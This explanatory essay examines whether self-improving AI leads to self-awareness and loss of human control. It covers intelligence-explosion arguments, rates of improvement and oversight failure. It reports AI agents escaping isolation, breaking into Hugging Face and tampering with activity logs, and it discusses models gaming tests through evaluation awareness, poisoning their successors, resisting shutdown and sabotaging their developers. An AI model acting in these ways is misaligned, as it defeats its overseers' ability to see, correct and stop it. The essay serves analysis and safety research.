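# Self-improving AI, self-awareness and human control: the arguments, the evidence and the proposed limits

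## What self-improvement, self-awareness and loss of control mean

According to a popular claim about artificial intelligence (AI), a machine that can improve its own design will grow more capable with each round, become self-aware, and escape human control. The best-known version comes from the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984. In them, a military computer network called Skynet becomes conscious and turns on humanity. The Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* recounted how, in the autumn of 2026, leaders and researchers at several AI companies spent a month warning in public that their systems seemed to be slipping out of human control.

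The claim combines three things that can occur separately. Self-improvement concerns what a system can do, particularly whether it can design AI. Self-awareness concerns the information a system has about itself. Loss of control concerns whether people can still correct the system, restrain it or shut it down. For example, a program can tune its own code to run faster without being self-aware. A chatbot can describe itself accurately and still be easy to switch off. A computer worm with little or no intelligence can spread beyond its creator's control.

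### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is the classic statement of the self-improvement part. Irving John Good, a British mathematician, had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in a book excerpt on Bookmate).

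Good assumes a machine that already beats everyone at every intellectual task, and the passage does not explain how anyone would build one. The step from there to a better machine is short and fairly plausible. Good's use of the word "unquestionably" is much harder to justify, because the ability to design a better machine leaves open how much better it would be, how long the work would take, and whether the next step would be harder than the last. A full argument needs premises about all three. The passage does not mention consciousness or self-awareness, and it mentions control only as a proviso. Good supported the project and opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

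In 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that as a machine improves "both itself and its model of itself", people will begin to see the phenomena they associate with the word "consciousness". The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015) quotes this prediction in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, along with Good's passage, though he leaves out Good's proviso about docility. Minsky's prediction conflates a machine's working model of itself with whatever people mean by consciousness, and the two need separate treatment.

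### How developers build a model

Good could only guess at what his machine would redesign. For present-day systems the answer is fairly concrete. An AI model is a large network of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. Engineers do not write the weights by hand; a training program finds them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the process in stages, which come down to roughly these steps:

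1. Data. Developers and data workers gather an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, and filter out harmful material.
2. Training. In pre-training, a program feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the result for use: developers train the model further on chosen examples, or reward good outputs and penalise bad ones.
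3. Testing. Developers alternate between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. Safety teams check what comes out for harmful behaviour.
4. Deployment. Developers connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, content filters or a web browser. A model that pursues a goal over many steps with such tools is an agent. The company may offer the finished system to the public, or use it inside its own walls, often before any release. The second practice is internal deployment.

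Each step has parts that can be improved, such as the rules that filter the data, the training code, the structure of the network, the rewards, the tests and the software around the model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training run. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out what to try next. Other jobs are more mundane. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has yet digitised, a task that AI may not take over for some time.

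The term "self-improvement" can be misleading. In the loop that AI companies describe, a model writes code, produces data or runs experiments, and the next training run produces a later model. The first model does not improve itself by changing its own weights. In 2015, Yampolskiy asked what the "self" is if most of the code changes from one generation to the next. He concluded that such a system is really trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals. In his interview with the Harvard Gazette, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compared the process to a family in which an AI makes a child, which makes a child of its own, and so on.

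Both better software and better chips can speed up AI self-improvement, but chips take longer. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas new hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. Most of the current argument therefore concerns software.

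### From assistance to full RSI

Programs that alter themselves have long been common, and most are no cause for alarm. Yampolskiy sorts them into three levels. Self-modification changes a program without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites its own code to hide from detection software. In weak self-improvement, a program gets better at a fixed job, but the gains soon run out. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and is applied to its own source code. The first pass might bring a 20% gain, the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be no further gain. Strong self-improvement is recursive, meaning that the system also gets better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory would count, but buying more memory would not, because it leaves the system no better at improving itself. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no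 working example of strong self-improvement.

He describes a truly recursive system as one that escapes diminishing returns, so that its improvements grow over time. This definition assumes that the loop accelerates, which is the point in dispute. Under a looser definition, which leaves that question to evidence, recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which an AI system helps build a better system, which is then better at building the next. In "full" RSI, no human takes part.

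*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article that ran in the Los Angeles Times, notes that AI companies disagree about the term RSI. Some apply it to any contribution by AI to improving models and others only to a fully autonomous process, so two executives can give opposite answers about whether they have RSI and both be right. On the looser definition, RSI has already begun. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the AP that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

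A company can instead be placed on a scale of automation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a scale with six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Near the low end, AI assists. Anthropic's staff worked this way between 2023 and 2025, when they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into their editors. At the level called "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. Higher up, AI "leads", which means it carries out most of a task from start to finish on a general instruction, still under human supervision. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at this level in August 2026. Full RSI lies at the far end, and no company claims to have reached it. The Hindustan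 Times reported in June 2026 that large models could build smaller ones on their own, and other large ones with human help, but that none could build its own successor.

Self-improvement varies both in how much of the work AI does and in who checks it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts their methods by the human role. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, changes are evaluated automatically, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements. Nearly all the papers fall into the second category. A company could in principle let AI write every line of code and still have a person approve each one, although human review would soon limit progress, however fast everything else went.

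Chen and colleagues also distinguish improvement against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests, from open-ended improvement, in which the system also rewrites the standard. Zittrain warns that if each AI is allowed to refine what counts as "better", its descendants a few generations later could be very different from anything the original makers had in mind.

Full RSI is also distinct from an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes a loop that runs, as some version does today, from one strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more computing power or human researchers. A loop could run without people and then fade, and progress could speed up considerably while people are still involved.

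### Consciousness and three kinds of self-knowledge

"Self-aware" is the vaguest word in the popular claim. In films it usually means *consciousness*, or having subjective experience, such as feeling pain. A phone accurately reports its own state when it warns that its battery is low, but nobody thinks this makes it conscious.

*Self-awareness*, in the functional sense, means that a system has usable information about what it is, how it behaves and what situation it is in. A coding agent would be self-aware in this sense if it worked out, from the files it can read, that it is running inside the company that trained it and that the code it is working on will train its successor. This kind of self-awareness matters in practice whether or not the agent experiences anything.

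*Introspection* is a narrower term, meaning access to one's own internal states or workings, as opposed to facts about oneself picked up from text. A model that describes itself as a neural network may only be repeating its training data. But if researchers secretly altered something inside the network and the model reported the change, the report would be evidence of introspection, because the model could not have learned about the change from any document.

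*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model asked to handle a company's email might notice that the names and dates look invented, and behave more carefully than it would in a real office. The *International AI Safety Report* found that between its January 2025 and February 2026 editions, it became more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Evaluation awareness is the form of self-knowledge that most plainly affects control, because a safety test is of little use if the model behaves well only during the test. This is true whether or not the model experiences anything.

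### A single incident and a lasting loss

In July 2026, OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and tried to tamper with records of their activity. OpenAI later traced the attack to its agents and moved to contain them.

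Whether that was a loss of control depends on the definition. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, found no agreed meaning in the literature. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines the term broadly enough to include a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a much narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees, based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to contain. A "deviation" does some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example. Pistillo and colleagues, several of whom also wrote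 the *Playbook*, class the incidents of 2026 as bounded.

The popular claim is that people lose control of AI and do not get it back. Loss of control in this sense is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Its persistence matters more than the size of the damage, and it could happen without extinction, for instance if copies of a system kept running on computers that nobody could find or switch off. The Hugging Face attack fell short of this because the correction did come, though late. It was a failure of oversight, the human ability to see what a system does, judge it and correct it in time.

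A system may break a rule because of a faulty instruction or a bug, without having a hostile aim. It may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. The difference matters for RSI because a misaligned system that helps to train its successor could pass on those aims. Pistillo and colleagues stress, however, that the danger could arise without full RSI or an intelligence explosion, if agents already do much of a company's research with few people watching.

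### Four questions for the evidence

With the terms apart, the popular claim becomes a set of questions that evidence can address one at a time.

Whether the loop accelerates depends partly on the returns to research effort, written *r*. After full automation, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, stays at the same rate if *r* equals 1, and slows if *r* is below 1. Acceleration also depends on bottlenecks such as computing power, and on generation time, which is the time between one system and its working successor.

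Oversight of a slow self-improvement loop could fail if inspectors cannot follow the work, and a fast loop might leave even good inspectors too little time.

Does self-awareness matter? If it does, the functional kinds are the ones to measure, and evaluation awareness first.

Which limits would help depends on the answers to the other questions. If computing power constrains the self-improvement loop, a cap on it would slow the loop. If the problem is research that outsiders cannot see, a right to inspect that research would help more than a cap.

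## The argument for loss of control, and whether it needs self-awareness

Later writers have filled the gaps in Good's argument in different ways. Put together from their work, the argument for loss of control runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems can do the work of designing AI systems.
2. The gains feed back into design, so that each better system helps to produce the next.
3. The loop outruns human review, because the new systems arrive too fast or are too hard to understand.
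4. Some system that comes out of the loop has aims that conflict with ours.
5. That system resists correction, and people cannot overcome its resistance.

The argument needs all five premises, so its conclusion is less certain than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. But a false premise would not prove that AI is safe because, as Pistillo and colleagues stress, people could also lose control without full RSI.

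### Which premises are empirical

The claim that AI can design AI is empirical, and there is already a fair amount of evidence for it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a system that Google used to improve the training of the language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reports a simpler test. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system in a single prompt to train as large a language model as it could. It trained a small one from scratch with no further help. When he asked for a better one, it tried a range of changes, apparently with some success. The result was far weaker than the system that built it, and Conitzer concludes only that AI can carry out many of the steps by itself, which is different from having radically new ideas. On the other side, Chan and colleagues note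 that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If AI still could not do some essential part of research after several generations of models, this premise would be in doubt.

The feedback premise is also empirical. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could prevent strong feedback: diminishing returns to research, shortages of computing power or data, tasks that resist automation, and processes such as long training runs that take months however good the researchers are. If a company kept adding automated researchers and saw no faster progress, that would be evidence against strong feedback. But the argument for loss of control does not require an intelligence explosion. It requires only that progress outpace the people checking it, which depends on how fast they can check as well as on how fast AI improves.

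So the premise about human review depends partly on a company's choices, because it can hire more reviewers or slow down. A test could refute the premise by automating most of a company's research, planting faults in the work, and finding that human reviewers still caught them in time.

The premise about conflicting aims rests partly on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis: any level of capability is compatible with any set of goals. This shows that a very capable system *could* have bad aims, but experiments are needed to find out how often training produces such systems. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce, then moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests. The AI still collected every key it could before opening the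 last chest, although half the keys were now useless. It had been rewarded only for opening chests but had learned to pursue keys, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The premise would fail if training reliably produced the aims that developers intended, or if any sufficiently capable system came to share human values on its own, but nobody has shown that either is true.

To resist correction, a system must be both disposed and able to do so. Researchers can test the disposition by giving a system an aim, threatening to shut it down and leaving it a way to prevent the shutdown. If misaligned systems reliably let people stop them even when they could have prevented it, that would count heavily against the premise. The ability is harder to test safely, because the systems that matter most do not exist yet.

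### How oversight could fail

Chan and colleagues, who include academics and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, give the fullest recent account of how automating AI research could weaken human control. They describe several ways this could happen, which can reinforce one another.

The simplest reason people could lose control of self-improving AI is lack of time. If years of progress take months, companies and governments have less time to notice a fault, agree on a response, or decide not to develop a capability. Some defences cannot speed up as much. AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another.

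People could also lose the skill to supervise. Researchers now notice many problems because they are doing the work themselves. As they do less of it, they notice fewer problems and gradually lose the expertise to recognise or repair them. This could happen even if AI improves at a modest pace. An engineer who has not debugged a training run for several years may still have the authority to stop one but be much worse at judging when to do so.

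Companies would probably have little choice but to use AI systems to check the work of other AI systems, because automated researchers could far outnumber human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a day. Models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a limit of one working day, so that capacity would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as today's. Even at the low end, a company with 2,000 human researchers would have a thousand automated ones for each of them. But Chan and colleagues also say that reliable oversight by AI is an unsolved problem, and recent generations of models have become harder to oversee. An AI checker might also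 share the faults of the system it checks, especially if both came from the same training process.

Finally, Chan and colleagues write that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. An agent that writes training examples, or the rules for grading them, has an opportunity to do this. A fault in one model would then pass to the next, and a later model might be better at concealing it. Misaligned systems could also escape the environments meant to contain them, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. More capable systems might run as persistent networks on computers outside their operators' reach. Chan and colleagues write that, at the extreme, such a loss of control could end with humanity marginalised or extinct.

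The paper describes all of this as something that could happen and does not estimate how likely it is. It also gives reasons for doubt. AI may become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time, and AI could also speed up safety research.

Requiring a person to approve each step may not help as much as it seems. Conitzer compares the approver to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to a fairly simple program in a familiar setting, people would find it very hard to reject a superhuman system's argument that an even more capable system is safe, and their approval would no longer mean much.

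A popular proposal is to automate alignment research, which is research on giving AI systems the aims that people intend. Conitzer argues that if people hand over this research entirely, their last piece of alignment work is building the system that takes over, and they have to get it right. He still regards the proposal as better than nothing. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a related regress. Developers might use fairly advanced systems to find ways of aligning stronger ones. If those systems didn't find an adequate plan, developers might need to build still more capable ones to find one, and so on, until they reached or passed the limit of what they could keep aligned.

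### Why almost any goal might lead to resistance

Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the usual explanation of why a system would resist correction even if nobody designed it to. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) summarises Omohundro's argument that every intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. Bostrom's version, known as instrumental convergence, is that a few subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Lists of these subgoals usually include self-preservation, resources and power.

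Bostrom's example is an AI that a factory owner tells to make as many paper clips as possible. Even if the AI does not value its own existence, it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would then make no more paper clips. It also has a reason to improve itself, since a more capable system would make more paper clips. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) divides this second incentive into getting better hardware, better software and better information about the world. It derives self-preservation from the hardware incentive, because being shut down would be the greatest possible loss of hardware. It also adds an incentive for the AI to keep its present goals through any upgrade.

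According to the argument, a system would have a reason to resist shutdown, but it may not act on that reason. To do so, it must choose its actions by their effect on some lasting goal and work out that shutdown would interfere with that goal. Today's language models may not fit that description very well, since training may leave them with a loose collection of habits, possibly including stopping when told to. A system with a small, finite task may also have little use for power. Proponents reply that small tasks are less safe than they look. Salib mentions a robot told to remove the dust from a single room, which might go on using resources indefinitely to recheck that no speck remained. These are thought experiments, and they do more to show that the danger is coherent than that it is likely.

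A system would also need the ability to win. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, lists six conditions for a superintelligent system to cause a fast catastrophe. The system must have, or quickly acquire, the necessary knowledge, turn it into control over things in the world, and misuse it. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, thinks the knowledge is the hardest part. A new weapon or manufacturing technology would need physical experiments, and intelligence can help choose the right experiment but can't make it run faster. In his simulation, even ideal choices of experiment led to a finishing time of 902 units when tests were slow, against 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster. That result follows fairly directly from the assumption that intelligence does not shorten a test, which is reasonable for biology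 or materials. But Luuk exempts purely digital domains, and these include much of AI research, hacking, and hiding copies of a program on other people's computers. His objection therefore weakens the case for sudden physical catastrophe more than the case for loss of control.

### Would an AI want a better successor?

The incentive to improve oneself can conflict with the incentive to keep one's goals. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* asks whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill your loved ones. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, uses this conflict to object that if people should fear a more capable AI because they cannot be sure of its aims, so should an AI that is thinking of building one. An AI that could not align its successor would therefore have good reason not to create it.

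An earlier version of this idea came from economics. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, including one whose job is to accumulate power. The first AI would then face the same control problem as its makers. Salib tries to do without this narrow assumption, so he goes through the ways in which an AI might keep a successor loyal:

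- It could copy its objective into the successor. But if the objective rewards each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two become rivals for resources.
- It could share a single objective with the successor, so that both get credit for the same paper clips. Goal misgeneralisation is then the problem. The first AI may have learned to care about bending metal into clips, while the second discovers that casting them is more efficient and learns to care about casting.
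- It could run exact copies of itself. If its goal refers to itself, as in "maximise the metal that *I* bend", each copy is again a competitor.
- It could build itself faster hardware. Salib grants that this is less risky, but it might require something like a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

On this account, an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk of doing so, and align the result. If it can align its successors before it can build them, it has no reason to hold back. Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and only later solve alignment, because most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at about human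 level, "at least if AIs have their way".

Salib's argument is about an AI system that is free to choose whether to take part in recursive self-improvement (RSI). Today, companies decide whether to build the next model, and their agents carry out tasks within that project. When Salib first posted his paper in May 2023, the leading model, GPT-4, was not much good at machine-learning research. AI systems have since taken on a large share of that work without any sign of a general refusal to help build their successors. This does not refute his argument, but it shows that RSI can proceed a long way before AI systems have that choice. If a company's model did refuse, the company would probably treat the refusal as a defect and train it away.

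Even a system that is free to choose might improve itself. It could start with improvements that carry little risk to its goals, such as better tools, more efficient code, or temporary copies that it deletes after use, and these might take it well beyond human level. Or it might expect its developers to replace it soon anyway, in which case a successor with roughly its own aims would serve its goals better than one with somebody else's. If most systems hold back out of concern for their goals, the first to improve themselves will be those that lack this concern or misjudge the risk. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* gives some theoretical support for the worry about misjudgement by showing that when an agent optimises imperfectly, its alignment can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself.

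Salib also suggests that, because people would go on building better models, AIs could cooperate to stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. He presents this as a way AI might save humanity from its own recklessness, but the AIs would clearly be overriding their developers. His objection weakens the case that an AI would choose to improve itself, but it relies on the same drive for self-preservation that makes an AI hard to correct.

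### What the argument requires of a mind

None of the five premises mentions experience. Whether a system can design a better network depends on its abilities. Feedback depends on whether a company uses the better system in its research, and review can fail because the reviewers are too few or too slow. "Aims" and "resistance" sound more mental, but in this argument they describe the outcomes a system's behaviour tends to bring about. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that searches for the plan most likely to prove a mathematical conjecture. If that plan harms people, the harm comes from a powerful search for the highest-scoring plan, not from ill will. Salib likewise says that his references to an AI's fears and beliefs can all be metaphorical, as long as the system acts as if it had them. In the Mail & Guardian, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah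 warns of AI escaping human control and notes that such systems need neither consciousness nor human-like intent.

Functional self-awareness, by contrast, makes resistance more likely and more effective, though the self-improvement loop can run without it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* argues that a system smarter than its operators would think of the off switch, just as they did, and prepare for it. To do so, it must represent itself as something people can switch off. Salib goes further and holds that *intentional* self-improvement requires situational awareness, since an agent that did not understand its own goals would not know what counts as an improvement. He adds in a footnote that people could still use narrow, unaware systems to improve AI, and calls this a serious danger. Some forms of resistance don't require self-awareness either, as computer worms show.

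### The introspection threshold

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make the strongest case for the popular view that self-awareness is what lets a machine improve without limit. They argue that a system can sustain self-improvement on its own only if it can introspect, by which they mean simulate its own operation and the effect of changes to it.

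The argument starts from a puzzle that the mathematician John von Neumann took up in the late 1940s. Machines that make other machines usually make simpler ones, whereas living things have produced descendants more complex than themselves. Von Neumann proposed a critical level of complexity above which a machine can build others at least as complex as itself, and below which each generation is simpler than the last. In his design, a self-reproducing machine carries a complete description of itself on a tape, which it first copies and then follows as instructions.

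It may seem that no program could contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that gets round this, now known as his second recursion theorem. A one-line program in the Python language shows the trick:

`c = 'c = %r; print(len(c %% c))'; print(len(c % c))`

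The text between the outer quotation marks is a template named `c`, and `%r` marks a gap in it. The expression `c % c` fills this gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, which rebuilds the entire line. The program then counts the characters and prints 51, its own length, without opening the file it is stored in. With a different instruction in place of the count, such a program could print its own text, search it or produce an altered copy.

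Kleene's theorem applies to any procedure *f* that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. For each such *f*, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), the program that *f* makes out of *e*. In symbols, this is φₑ ≃ φ_f(e), where φₑ is the function that program *e* computes. In effect, a programmer can write "take my own source code and do the following with it" and be sure that some program does just that.

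Zhang and colleagues choose an *f* with three parts. The first simulates a given program for at most *T* steps, because some programs never stop and *f* has to finish. The second scores the simulated run. The third uses the score to rewrite the program's text. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that does all this to itself. It simulates its own code, scores the run and outputs a modified version, which runs next and can do the same again.

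### What the theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this type can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of self-modifications, and can even replace the part that does the modifying. They also prove something close to the converse, that a finite program able to rewrite itself completely, in a directed way and without outside help, must contain a description of its whole working body and a way to read it.

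Neither result shows that the program gets better, since "any other program" includes all the worse ones. The paper acknowledges this and proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change is an improvement. Its program relies instead on a score from a limited simulation, which can mispredict what happens later. The paper also draws a comparison with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that nobody can build in full and that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial.

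The step from these theorems to language models is an analogy. The paper calls the introspection threshold a conjecture and says there is no single measure of a model's "complexity" that would locate it. It cites supporting evidence that self-improvement in current models tends to stall. A model that repeatedly revises its own answers stops improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback its revisions often make the answers worse. But poor introspection is only one possible cause. The paper also discusses model collapse, the decline that occurs when successive models train on the output of earlier ones, and acknowledges that this would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

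The larger gap is that the theorems assume a system working "without outside help". But an agent at an AI company may be able to read the files containing the company's training code, data and model weights, and test results come from outside. Human researchers have built every generation of language models without a description of their own brains, and with only a patchy understanding of the networks they were improving. Conitzer's small experiment did not require the AI to inspect its own weights either. The theorems show that a closed system needs a description of itself to rewrite every part of itself, but not that an AI must introspect to build a better AI.

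Zhang and colleagues conclude that present models have "quasi-introspection". From a review of published tests, they judge that models have a partial picture of their own abilities, predict their own behaviour weakly, detect their own errors unreliably, and modify themselves only in shallow ways. They suggest some structural reasons for this: a model's weights are far too large to fit into the text it can process at once, a single pass through the network allows only a limited amount of computation, and a model that reports uncertainty may be repeating the way people write about it. They find no evidence that any current model has crossed their threshold. They stress that the threshold concerns a function, not subjective experience, and leave open whether a system that crossed it would be conscious.

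### What self-awareness could change

Even if self-improvement can proceed without self-awareness, self-awareness could make it more dangerous. One reason is that a system could deliberately remove the parts of its code or training that made it refuse certain requests if it knew which parts those were. A less informed system would have to make random changes and see what happened. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their first theorem that if a program can rewrite all of its own code, no safety rule written into that code is guaranteed to survive, so the rule has to be enforced from somewhere the program cannot write to. This conclusion depends on the program's write access rather than on self-awareness, so it applies to any agent with permission to edit its own safeguards.

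The authors also hope that if AI systems cannot cross the threshold, they will always depend on outside feedback to keep improving, which would keep people involved. They may be right about the dependence, but it would not guarantee human involvement. The feedback could come from an automatic test of whether code runs or a proof is valid, and such a test can operate for months without anyone looking at it.

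A system with evaluation awareness could also behave differently when watched, which takes much less than the full introspection described in the theorems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* discusses the extreme case, the "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to succeed. Self-improvement makes this worse, because the system that passed the test may help to build one that nobody has tested. A misaligned model that could recognise a test might pass it and go on to work on its successor with its developers' approval, whereas one that could not would tend to reveal its aims, and they could retrain or discard it.

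## What different rates of improvement imply

One premise of the argument for loss of control is that each better AI system helps to produce the next. That could be true whether progress runs away, stays steady or fades. Which of these happens depends mostly on how much research each further improvement takes and how quickly that research can be turned into a working system.

### The four-year runaway

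The simplest version of the runaway argument is about speed alone. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Staring Into the Singularity*, gave it in a few lines, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. Suppose that AI systems as good as human engineers take over the design of faster computers, and that they run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes them two years. They now work twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' work in one year, and speed doubles again. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on:

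2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

In theory, speed becomes infinite four years after AI matches human engineers. Each doubling takes half the time left before that point, so there is no limit to how many doublings can happen before it.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published a model of this kind in 1985. Toby Ord of Oxford University retells it with the same two-year first doubling and four-year limit. Mathematicians call such a limit a singularity, a point at which a quantity grows beyond every finite value. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The claim is that the curve could describe events well for long enough to matter before it stops applying.

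The two years in Yudkowsky's version are "subjective" years, meaning years of work as the researcher experiences them. His argument includes no reason why every doubling should take the same two years of work. In a prompt reply on an internet mailing list, *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the constant doubling time. In the same thread, Leitl (1996) argued that even human engineers were not keeping up the pace, because the speed at which computers could move data in and out of memory was hardly rising.

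Yudkowsky (1998) largely agreed two years later in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, where he called the scenario an illustration of positive feedback and wrote that continuing the doubling time forever "is not justified". He still expected a singularity, and thought the scenario understated the case because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. The sum does not support those separate predictions. According to Chalmers, the 1996 essay forecast a singularity by 2021, and Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing the date and the argument from hardware trends.

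### Changing one assumption at a time

Changing the constant rate while keeping everything else the same shows how much depends on it. Suppose the first doubling always takes two years, and systems running twice as fast always do twice as much research in a year. Only the amount of research needed for the next doubling varies.

If each doubling of speed needs twice as much research as the last, the systems work twice as fast on a job that is twice as big, so every doubling takes two years. This steady exponential growth never becomes a runaway, and the systems are 32 times as fast after ten years.

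If the first doubling takes 2 years and each later one needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 1.5 years, the third about 13.5 months, and each one after that three-quarters as long as the last. These times add up to 8 years. So improvements can keep getting harder and the model still reaches infinity, only later. Greater difficulty prevents a runaway only if it grows at least as fast as research capacity.

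If each doubling needs three times as much research, the first four doublings take 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years and 6.75 years. The third arrives after 9.5 years and the fourth after more than 16. Progress never stops, but it keeps slowing, even though AI does all the research.

Suppose each doubling still takes a constant amount of research, as in Yudkowsky's example, but none can take less than three months, perhaps because a training run or a factory needs that long. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months as before, and every later one also takes three months. Growth settles at four doublings, or 16-fold, a year. The systems never become infinitely fast, but after five and a half years they are 2,048 times as fast as at the start.

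### Where *r* comes from

Economists have an equation for this contest between growing research capacity and rising difficulty. Charles Jones introduced its basic form in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI software, it says:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is software efficiency, or how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power. *S* is the amount of research effort, and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is called "fishing out". With the same team, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β.

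While people do the research, better software does not create more researchers. After full automation it does. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so *S* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *S*, and absorbing the constant of proportion into *k*, gives:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *k* × *A*^(λ−β)

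If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If the two are equal, *A* drops out and growth is steadily exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The returns to research effort are the ratio of the two:

*r* = λ / β

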